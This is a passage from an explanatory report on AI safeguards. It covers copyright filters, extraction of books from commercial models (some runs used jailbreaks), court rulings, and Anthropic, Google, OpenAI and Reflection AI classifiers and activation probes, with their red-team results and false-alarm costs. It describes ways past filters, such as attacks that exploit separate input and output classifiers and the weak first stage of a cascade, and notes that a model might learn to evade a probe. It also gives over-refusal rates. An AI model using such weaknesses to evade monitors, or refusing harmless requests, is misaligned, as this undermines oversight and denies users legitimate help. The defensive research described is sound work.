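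To estimate how much exact matching misses, the researchers also counted passages that closely resembled the training text. They used BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share, and treated anything above 0.75 as memorised. In the worst case, this found twice as many memorised passages as exact matching. They chose 0.75 by looking at examples, and warned that the measure probably flags some passages a person would not consider copied and misses some that a person would.

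These experiments used older models, including GPT-3 and GPT-Neo, and GitHub has had four years to change its filter. But the argument about exact matching still applies to any filter that depends on it, however good the model is. Microsoft's rules for news and web content also cover text that is "substantially similar", which should catch some near-copies, but Microsoft does not define how similar a text has to be. Looser matching can also flag text that nobody copied.

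### Recovering whole books from commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger problem than near-copies of a single function or verse. In August and September 2025, the researchers tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models. All but *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* were in copyright in the United States. The researchers gave the models only a short passage of a book's text at the start, so any further text had to come from the model.

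They measured the share of each book that the model reproduced in the right order and nearly word for word. A program found runs of identical words and joined those separated by only a few differing words. It then discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words, because short matches can be coincidences. The score, near-verbatim recall, is

nv-recall = m / |B|

where m is the number of matching words that remain and |B| is the length of the book in words. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3,200 words of the first Harry Potter novel, which has roughly 80,000, so its score was 4%. The measure is strict. A passage of 60 copied words counts for nothing, although it would be far over Microsoft's limit for lyrics.

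The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* are below. The cost covers generating the text but not any attempts to find a jailbreak.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Jailbreak used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No | $8.16 |
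| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. With one novel, *The Duchess War*, the researchers got no usable start from any of the four models. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it. This attempt also failed on all four, which supports the view that the models had memorized the text they reproduced from other books.

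The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers chose different settings for each one, generally those that recovered the most text, and each figure comes from a single run. GPT-4.1's score is low partly because it refused at the end of the first chapter. Its refusals were inconsistent, and a more laborious procedure that treated each chapter separately recovered more text. The books were also mostly ones that an earlier study found another model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorized, so the results are weak evidence about an average book.

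Safeguards interfered with some runs. Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to an explanation of Google's protection against reciting copyrighted material, until the researchers found settings that largely avoided this. Grok refused to continue *1984* at the 24th request. But the researchers could often make hundreds of requests in one run without any filter stopping them.

Ahmed and colleagues did not test Microsoft's filter. Passages of several thousand words are far above every minimum length Microsoft sets for text, so length would not have prevented a match. But the filter's documented categories don't include novels, and it could not match any of these passages unless the novel they came from was in its index.

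A matching filter would miss some of the output even with a complete index. GPT-4.1 scored zero for near-verbatim copying of *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote scenes with the same characters and much the same events in different words. Copyright law can extend beyond near-verbatim copying, so a zero score does not mean an answer is safe to publish.

All four models are old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers told the models' developers about the results on September 9, 2025, and when they checked again three months later, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Buying or even pirating a novel is much easier than recovering it this way. A bigger practical concern than lost sales of *Harry Potter* is that a business will publish a copied passage without realising it, especially since two of the four models required no jailbreak.

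### Microsoft's promise to its customers

A business that publishes copied text can face a claim whether or not its filter detected the copying. Microsoft offers to take on part of that risk, and began with its Copilot assistants. In *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, the executives Smith and Nowbar explain that if someone sues a commercial customer for copyright infringement over what a Copilot wrote, Microsoft will defend the customer and pay any judgment or settlement. In November 2023 Microsoft extended the promise to its Azure OpenAI service and renamed it the Customer Copyright Commitment. Microsoft says the commitment also applies to Anthropic's models when customers use them inside covered products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

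The contract published by Microsoft sets five conditions:

- The customer did not disable or evade the product's filters and other safety systems while producing the disputed output.
- The customer did not use the output in a way that it knew, or should have known, was likely to infringe somebody's rights.
- The customer had the right to use the material it put into the system.
- The claim is not about a trademark.
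- If the product lets customers configure its system message or safety systems, the customer put in place every safeguard on a list that Microsoft publishes separately.

That list is Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. Everyone who builds on Azure OpenAI must include a system message that directs the model to avoid infringing copyright. They must also test their application for reproduced third-party content, deal with any significant copying that continues, keep a report of the results, and give it to Microsoft if a claim arises.

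Applications for open-ended writing or for code need filters as well:

| | Writing | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Protected-material filter | Must block | May block or annotate; with annotation, the customer must comply with the cited licence |
| Jailbreak filter | Must block | Must block |
| Output that an asynchronous filter flags late | Outside the commitment | Outside the commitment unless the customer complies with the cited licence |

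The jailbreak filter is the prompt shield that checks users' messages. Microsoft does not explain in its list why it requires this filter, but a user who can get the model to break its rules may also get it to reproduce protected text, as happened with Claude and GPT-4.1 in the book experiments.

Annotation can be enough for code because public code often comes with a licence that a programmer can follow, for instance by naming the original author. Microsoft's text filter returns only true or false, so a label on a song lyric would give the customer no terms to comply with. When a code citation reads "NOASSERTION", the customer cannot tell how to comply and would do better to replace the code.

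An asynchronous filter returns its result after the user has seen the text. Since May 2024, the commitment has not covered text flagged this way.

A customer's requirements therefore depend on the product. The travel company's chatbot mainly answers questions about trips, so it might fall under "all other use cases", for which Microsoft lists no additional filters. The company would still need the system message and the test report. If it added a tool for writing travel articles, it would need both filters in blocking mode. Customers of GitHub's products must either set duplicate detection to "Block" or comply with the licences it cites. GitHub originally promised protection only to customers who used blocking, and later extended it to those who use the references.

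To meet these conditions, the customer must have the filter on, but the filter need not have caught the copy. The promise is therefore most valuable when the filter fails, for example with a program published after April 2023. It is worth much less to a customer who ignored a warning, since Microsoft could argue that the customer should have known about the risk.

The conditions may be harder to meet than they look. The analyst Berry (2025) concluded that few customers would meet them, and that compliance would probably bring extra costs and training. None of the listed safeguards is technically difficult, but the customer has to prove that all of them were in place when the application produced the disputed text, which may be long before anyone sues.

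Microsoft can also revise the list without altering the contract, and existing services generally get six months to adapt, according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026). An August 2026 contract revision replaced a condition naming Azure OpenAI with one rule for every covered product that customers can configure. The rule applies even to customers who keep the default settings. A company that wants to rely on the commitment should keep dated copies of its settings, its test reports and Microsoft's list.

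### What the courts have decided

Microsoft's promise covers only what a model produces for a customer, and an output filter controls only what reaches the user. Neither affects whether the developer was allowed to train the model on a work, or whether a model that has memorised the work is itself an unlawful copy. A court can answer each of these questions differently.

The Regional Court of Munich I addressed two of them on November 11, 2025, in a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The claimant was GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word when users made simple requests.

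The court largely agreed with GEMA. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, it found that the models behind ChatGPT versions 4 and 4o contained the lyrics in a form that could be reproduced, and it treated this memorisation as a reproduction under copyright law. German law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court held that this exception covered neither the memorisation nor the output.

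The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics both in the model and in its outputs (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000. OpenAI must also disclose how far it reproduced the lyrics and how much it earned from them, and compensate GEMA. The court rejected only the claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

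A filter with the nine songs in its index could help OpenAI obey the part of the order about outputs, but the lyrics would remain in the model, which the order also forbids. In *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, Bird & Bird expects that compliance may take several measures, including internal rules on outputs, filters that block reproductions, and licensing or retraining for future versions. Of these, only licensing and retraining deal with the copy inside the model.

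The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the German music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union may settle some of the legal questions first in C-250/25, a Hungarian case that the Munich court mentioned.

On that same day in July, the Munich court also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". *KI-Urteil* reports that Suno may not reproduce the songs or train its model on them without permission. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* adds that the decision forbids outputs that closely imitate them. Here too, a filter could address the outputs but not the ban on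 training. This judgment is not final either.

American courts have been more favourable to developers. Ahmed and colleagues summarise two decisions from June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges found that training a language model on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. Fair use is a defence under US law that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had not produced compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books.

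An output filter can therefore influence a US case about training, even though it does not change the training itself. If the filter works, authors will find it harder to show a court that the model reproduces their books. The book experiments suggest that determined researchers can now obtain such evidence for some works, but a court may give less weight to text obtained with a jailbreak or at considerable expense. That objection is weaker for Gemini and Grok, which reproduced most of a novel without a jailbreak and for less than $10.

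Ahmed and colleagues also mention the view that perfect safeguards may be impossible, and that the standard might therefore have to be a developer's reasonable best efforts. Under that standard, a filter that sometimes fails could still help its owner in court, though it would help less if its index were outdated.

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a US lawsuit over song lyrics, Anthropic agreed with the music publishers to maintain its guardrails against reproducing lyrics. The agreement helps the publishers by limiting copying before the court reaches a judgment, but it does not decide whether Anthropic was entitled to train its models on the lyrics.

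## How do the strongest classifiers combine signals from inside and outside the model?

A protected-material filter can look up a song in an index, but a filter against explanations of how to make a chemical weapon has to generalise from examples, because no index could list every possible explanation. Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers to do this, concentrating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version examined only text. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 also examines the internal activations of the model it guards and costs far less to run.

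### The 2025 version

The "constitution" is a written list of rules that permits recipes for mustard, for example, but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic used its language model Claude to write training examples from these rules, then translated some into other languages and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks. It trained an input classifier for prompts and an output classifier for answers on this data, adding harmless queries from a contractor to limit false alarms.

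The first prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a two-month test. For a reward of up to $15,000, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one strategy that would make the model answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

A revised version greatly reduced both problems. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not a statistically significant increase.

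### Checking the answer together with the prompt

Further testing found two families of attack that got past the 2025 design. Both exploited its use of two separate classifiers, neither of which examined the whole exchange. For example, an instruction to mix two liquids in equal parts is harmless after a question about paint but may be harmful after a question about cleaning products. A classifier that receives only the answer cannot distinguish the two cases.

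The attacks also made the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Under two of the attacks, its score fell to 49% and 32.3%. An attacker who gets past the filters this way therefore gets much less reliable help with chemistry. Anthropic did not find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

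Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt. It checks the prompt alone first, then checks the conversation again as each batch of new tokens arrives, and can stop an answer partway through. It needed no special training, because Anthropic reused its existing input classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the answer as well. The safeguards then used about 50% more compute, because a Haiku-sized model was reading answers that a smaller model had read before.

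### Sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier

Most requests have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. Anthropic's next system therefore used a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a classifier roughly three times its size. A flag from the small classifier leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so Anthropic could set the small classifier's threshold low without annoying users.

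If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses about 0.33 units on every exchange and the larger one adds an average of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units. The small classifier therefore accounts for 77% of the 0.43-unit total, so any further large saving had to come from reducing the compute used by the first stage.

The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. Updating the larger classifier cut compute by a factor of three by itself, so more of the saving came from newer models and better engineering than from the cascade.

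A cascade also has a built-in weakness because an attack that the first stage doesn't flag never reaches the second. Anthropic tried to limit this by choosing a first-stage threshold that flagged the vast majority of its internal red-teaming examples.

### The linear probe

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The next layer uses them, and the system then normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

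z_t = W · ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t stands for the activations at token t, W for the weights that the probe learned in training, and b for a constant. Anthropic uses the activations of every layer, because probes on fewer layers let more attacks through. The result, z_t, is called a logit and can be any number. The following formula converts it into an estimated probability of harm:

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

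A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, a logit of 2 to about 88%, and a logit of −2 to about 12%.

A single odd token can produce a high logit in a harmless conversation. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

With a window of four tokens instead of 16, logits of −3, −3, 5 and −3 would average −1, which is a score of 27%, although the third token alone would score 99%. Harmful passages tend to keep the logits high for many tokens in a row, so their average stays high too. In live use, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average that mixes each new logit with the previous average, so the server has to store only one number per conversation.

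The training labels cause another difficulty, because each applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations may open with the same innocent chemistry question before one of them turns to weapons. The opening then appears in the training data once as "harmful" and once as "harmless", which would teach the probe to give it 50%. Anthropic avoids this by weighting the error at each token:

w_t = e^(z̄_t) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s)

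The sum runs over all tokens s in the exchange. With just three tokens, whose smoothed logits were −4, −4 and 2, the last would carry 99.5% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the penalty falls on the token with the highest smoothed logit, which is the closest to causing a false alarm. A probe trained with both smoothing and weighting let fewer attacks through than one trained with either alone.

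Running the probe takes almost no computation. Anthropic estimates that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Earlier probes were much weaker than the best text classifiers. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 forerunner from Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reported probes that matched a classifier 2% of the guarded model's size. The newer probe nearly matched the larger of the two classifiers in the cascade, which was made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and beat the smaller one. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not gone into training. Anthropic set each filter's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. However, the probe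 flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it block answers on its own.

### Averaging the two scores

The system that Anthropic calls production-grade replaces the cascade's small classifier with the probe. The probe scores every exchange, and if its score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then combines the two logits:

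z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose a medical student asks how nerve agents affect the body. The probe gives a logit of 1.2 (77%), high enough for escalation, but the classifier gives −2.4 (8%). The final logit is 0.55 × 1.2 + 0.45 × (−2.4) = 0.66 − 1.08 = −0.42, or about 40%. If the system blocks at 50%, the student gets an answer. If the classifier had given 0.8, the final logit would have been 1.02, or 73%, and the system would have blocked the answer.

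Averaging works best when the two filters miss different attacks. Anthropic compared how pairs of filters ranked the same jailbreak attempts by how suspicious they looked. The probe's ranking matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier's less closely than the smaller text classifier's did. Averaging the two text classifiers helped only modestly, while averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier did substantially better than either alone. Anthropic chose the best weights using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

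The probe learned from the same kind of data as the text classifiers, and one of Anthropic's text classifiers supplied its training labels, so its training doesn't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that the two kinds of filter start from different material. Both text classifiers are relatively small models from one company and read the same words, so wording that misleads one will often mislead the other. The probe reads the activations of a larger model, which has to interpret a disguised request in order to answer it. Those activations may contain traces of that interpretation even when a small classifier could not recover the meaning from the text. However, the probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, while a text classifier can account for more complicated relationships between parts of a conversation. Anthropic measured the disagreement between the filters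 but did not test its cause, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

The second opinion applies only to exchanges that the probe escalates, about 5.5% of traffic. For the remaining 94.5%, the probe's verdict is final.

### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic tested four successive systems by paying people to attack them. Participants had to find a strategy for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of key points, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on at least six questions.

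The table's first row is Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the 2025 design, with separate input and output classifiers. The 95% intervals come from a Poisson model, which assumes that vulnerabilities are discovered randomly and independently. The amount of computation is given relative to the first row.

| System | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
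|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

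Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the probe-based system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate over a month of real traffic, starting on December 1, 2025, with the system running in the background. It calls this an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38 points from 2025. But the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the drop from that baseline is about a third. The probe-based system also refused more traffic than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade did. All these rates are low. At 0.05%, the system refuses one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals may be correct.

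The evidence on robustness is even weaker because it depends on very few discovered vulnerabilities. At the rate found for the separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If the two systems were equally strong, that many queries would still yield one or none about 12% of the time by chance. One more discovery would have doubled the newest system's rate and put it slightly above the rates of its two predecessors.

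Together, the three systems that examine whole exchanges had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. If all the systems were equally strong, a difference at least this large in their favour would occur less than 5% of the time. This is evidence that the exchange classifier is a real improvement, but the data cannot show whether adding the probe made the system any harder to break. The calculation also overstates the evidence for an improvement, because it treats queries as independent trials when one person may send thousands of related ones.

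Conditions also changed between the tests. The tests used three different models, and a newer one may refuse more on its own. Anthropic argues that the choice of model matters little because robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, it replaced four of the eight questions and showed participants the old questions with their grading lists, which should have made attacks easier to develop. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, so participants had less reason to submit partial successes, which can still count as high-risk vulnerabilities.

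Universal jailbreaks, which matter most to Anthropic, show a similar pattern. Participants found four attacks on the separate classifiers that worked on all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found one against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Participants in the bounty programmes for the two-stage cascade and the probe-based system found none, although they spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the probe-based system.

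Anthropic reports in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools, so its clean record depended partly on who was attacking it. Anthropic mentions no such jailbreaks for the probe-based system, and says that the British and American government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI tested various versions. The lack of a universal jailbreak after 1,736 hours is good evidence that finding one is hard for people who join a bounty programme, but much weaker evidence that it would be hard for a well-equipped team.

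### Between an integrated check and a standalone filter

Like a standalone filter, a linear probe is a separate program with its own training and threshold, and it does not change the model's answer unless the surrounding software acts on its score. A system message cannot make the probe more permissive, and the model can comply with a forbidden request even when the probe flags it.

But like an integrated check, the probe depends on the model. Its weights apply only to one model's activations, so a vendor has to train a new probe for each new model. A company that rents a model through an ordinary text interface can't build a probe because it doesn't receive the activations.

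The probe also has to run inside the software that serves the model. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes a tool for this, explains that this software processes pieces of many users' requests together and rearranges them at every step. The tool has to track which activations belong to which user, or one customer's request could trigger an alarm on another's. Running the probe there also lets it stop an answer before the model writes the harmful words. Anthropic found in its own tests that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

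Anthropic says a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. But Anthropic's red-teaming did not measure the probe's contribution separately, and Google's tests give reason for caution.

### Google's probes for cyberattacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes now used to protect Gemini, Google's language model. These requests are hard for any filter to classify because an attacker and a security engineer may ask for nearly the same thing.

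The Google design reads only the prompt, at one middle layer of the model. Its cascade also differs from Anthropic's. A low probe score lets the request through, a high one marks it as an attack, and only requests with scores in between go to a language model, whose verdict replaces the probe's. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cascade of this type made slightly fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

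Long prompts were the main obstacle. A basic probe that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99% of the attacks in prompts approaching a million tokens, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average. Kramár and colleagues instead averaged scores over ten-token windows and used the highest average. The probe they selected missed 3% of the same attacks, even though it was trained only on short prompts.

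The selected probe missed 2.4% of well-known jailbreaks, against 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash working as a text classifier. On attacks that another model wrote for the test, the probe did worse, missing 42.5% against Flash's 20.7%. This supports the idea that the two kinds of filter have different weaknesses. It also shows that reading activations does not by itself make a filter hard to fool, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Some of the misses resulted from Google's choice of thresholds, which gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.

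### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

The first stage of the biology monitor that OpenAI described in 2025 for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 has a simpler task than the first stage of Anthropic's system. As Anthropic points out, OpenAI's first stage selects content by subject, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content.

Recognising a subject is easier than recognising bad intent, so a small classifier can probably do it more reliably. But it also sends every biology student's homework to the second stage, which uses more compute. This is manageable if few users ask about biology, but it would work badly for computer security on a service full of programmers, because too much of the traffic would go to the second stage. A topic classifier can also miss a request whose subject is well disguised, so the second stage never examines it.

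The monitor works alongside GPT-5's own training. OpenAI trained the model to produce "safe completions", an approach that focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the user means harm. OpenAI had biology in mind, among other subjects, because a harmless general explanation can become dangerous when it includes more detail.

OpenAI has since adopted probes too, to monitor its internal AI agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, two more automated stages and human reviewers.

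### A probe that works without a second classifier

In November 2026, Reflection AI published a probe for detecting cyber misuse that works without a second stage. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that earlier probes needed a text classifier behind them because they were not accurate enough. Their probe, ICP, has about 350,000 parameters and reads one layer of the company's Beam model. It updates a running summary of the conversation at every token, so early messages can affect the scores of later ones.

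Alfano and colleagues also used finer training labels than Anthropic. They split each conversation into chunks containing one request, action or explanation each, and had a language model label more than a million of these chunks. The probe could therefore learn to raise its score at a harmful request and lower it again when the model refuses.

With thresholds intended to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, ICP detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model that Alfano and colleagues used as a text classifier, detected 72.7%. The gap was much smaller when the task was only to recognise that a conversation contained harmful content, with ICP detecting 94.1% and Kimi K3 92.6%. ICP's main advantage is in locating the harmful chunk, which matters if the system is to interrupt an agent before it acts. Within harmful conversations, ICP also flagged 21% of the chunks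 labelled harmless, although many of those looked harmful when the researchers read them.

Text classifiers still did better on some tests. ICP flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while Kimi K3 flagged only 0.03%, though the two methods had to judge the sessions differently. On single requests about cyberattacks, ICP caught slightly more harmful ones (78.7% against 75.5%) but flagged about twice as many harmless ones. Checking ICP's results with a text classifier would therefore probably still be useful, particularly for reducing false alarms.

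Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had used successfully against Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted every attack that ICP flagged by the end of the answer as blocked. The number of harmful behaviours with at least one successful attack fell from 77 to 16, out of 88 kinds tested. The agent had developed these attacks without feedback from ICP, so the test shows how well the probe handles recorded attacks but not how well it would handle an attacker who adapts to it.

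The four designs differ mainly in what triggers a closer look and how the system reaches its final verdict:

| Design | First check | When a second check follows | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Probe on all layers; prompt and answer | The probe's score is high | Weighted average of probe and text classifier |
| Google, cyberattacks | Probe on one layer; prompt only | The probe's score is uncertain | Language model in uncertain cases, probe in the rest |
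| OpenAI, biology | Topic classifier | The subject is biology | More expensive classifier |
| Reflection AI, cyberattacks | Probe on one layer; whole conversation, including tool calls | Never | Probe |

All four are meant to stop people from misusing a model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor Google addressed whether a probe would still work if the model itself were trying to avoid detection. A model could learn to evade a probe if its developer used the probe's scores as a reward in training. Alfano and colleagues are interested in using ICP's scores that way, and list resistance to evasion among their unsolved problems.

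## What do separate filters cost, and where do deployments leave gaps?

Attacks are rare on most services, so even an accurate filter can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them attacks, and its filter catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. The filter flags 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

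### Why most alarms can be false

A filter's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, depends on how common attacks are:

precision = π × D / (π × D + (1 − π) × FA)

Here π is the share of requests that are attacks, D is the share of attacks that the filter detects, and FA is its false positive rate. When attacks are this rare, better detection hardly improves precision. Even if the filter caught all 100 attacks, 99% of its alarms would be false. A lower false positive rate helps much more:

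| False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Even at 0.05%, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system refused, five out of six alarms would be false.

The effect of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If the 1% filter blocks every request it flags, 9,999 people wrongly get an error message instead of an answer. If staff spend one minute reviewing each alarm, the 1% filter creates 168 hours of work and the 0.05% filter about ten. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar calculation and suggests checking only at important moments, such as before a large bank transfer. Attacks make up a larger share of what the filter checks at those moments, and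 a false alarm does little harm compared with the theft a check might prevent.

Published tests rarely show the problem, because attacks make up so much of their test sets. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of an attack in an agent's recorded actions. In test sets that also included normal records, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share.

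They then tested their own detectors. One ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one 87.9% of the time. Even if 2% of sessions were hijacked, which is 200 times the attack rate in the example above, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At the same 2% rate, AlignmentCheck, the auditor in Meta's LlamaFirewall package, would raise about nine when run on an open model.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found the same with filters for prompt injection. Two filters they trained had F1 scores above 98% on ordinary test data, but if only one input in 1,000 were an attack, their precision would be 7.0% and 3.8%.

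False alarms also fall mostly on certain users. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public sources, and the better of the two filters flagged 31% of them. Its confidence scores were near the maximum for most of these mistakes, so a different threshold would not have fixed them. Adding 419 harmless security-related prompts to the training data cut the false alarm rate from 48% to 0.1% on prompts written in the same style but made no real difference on the public prompts. A security team could therefore find a filter unusable even though its average false positive rate is acceptable.

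False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because agents trigger so many checks. If an agent reads 20 tool outputs during a task and each has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 18%, assuming the errors are independent. If the chance per output is 0.05%, the total falls to 1%. This is why Liu compared detectors at a low false alarm rate. But Liu set each threshold using the same harmless texts that appeared in the test. A company can't do that in advance, so a detector may raise more false alarms in real use.

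### How long each check takes

Guardrails add delay and cost to every request without adding a feature that users asked for, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Artificial Analysis ran this test in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of the guardrails tested. An input check can often run alongside the main model, so the user doesn't notice it. An output check is more noticeable because it may have to delay the answer.

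Most published timings come from researchers promoting their own filters, but they give a reasonable idea of how long filters take. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares a new probe with well-known classifiers such as Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, all on a consumer graphics card. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) presents a much smaller classifier. *RealGuard* (2026) compares its own filter with GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

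Two other papers timed models that act as judges. The judges in *Our Own Jev* (2026) read a whole session at once, and those in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) grade answers against a list of criteria. A guardrail that uses a language model to judge content would have similar delays, although neither paper's task is safety filtering.

| Type of check | Typical delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
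| Probe that shares the main model's own run | 4 ms | *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* |
| Very small text classifier | 41 ms | *Reflex-Guard* |
| Classifier with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 50–90 ms | *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* |
| Classifier with 8 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning | 792 ms | *RealGuard* |
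| In-house judges with 4 and 27 billion parameters | 176 and 596 ms | *Our Own Jev* |
| Three large general-purpose models as judges | 2.4, 12.1 and 16.5 seconds | *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* |

Hardware and text length differ across this table, so small gaps mean little. But the gap between a small classifier and a large judge is real, and few people would wait an extra 12 seconds for every chatbot answer.

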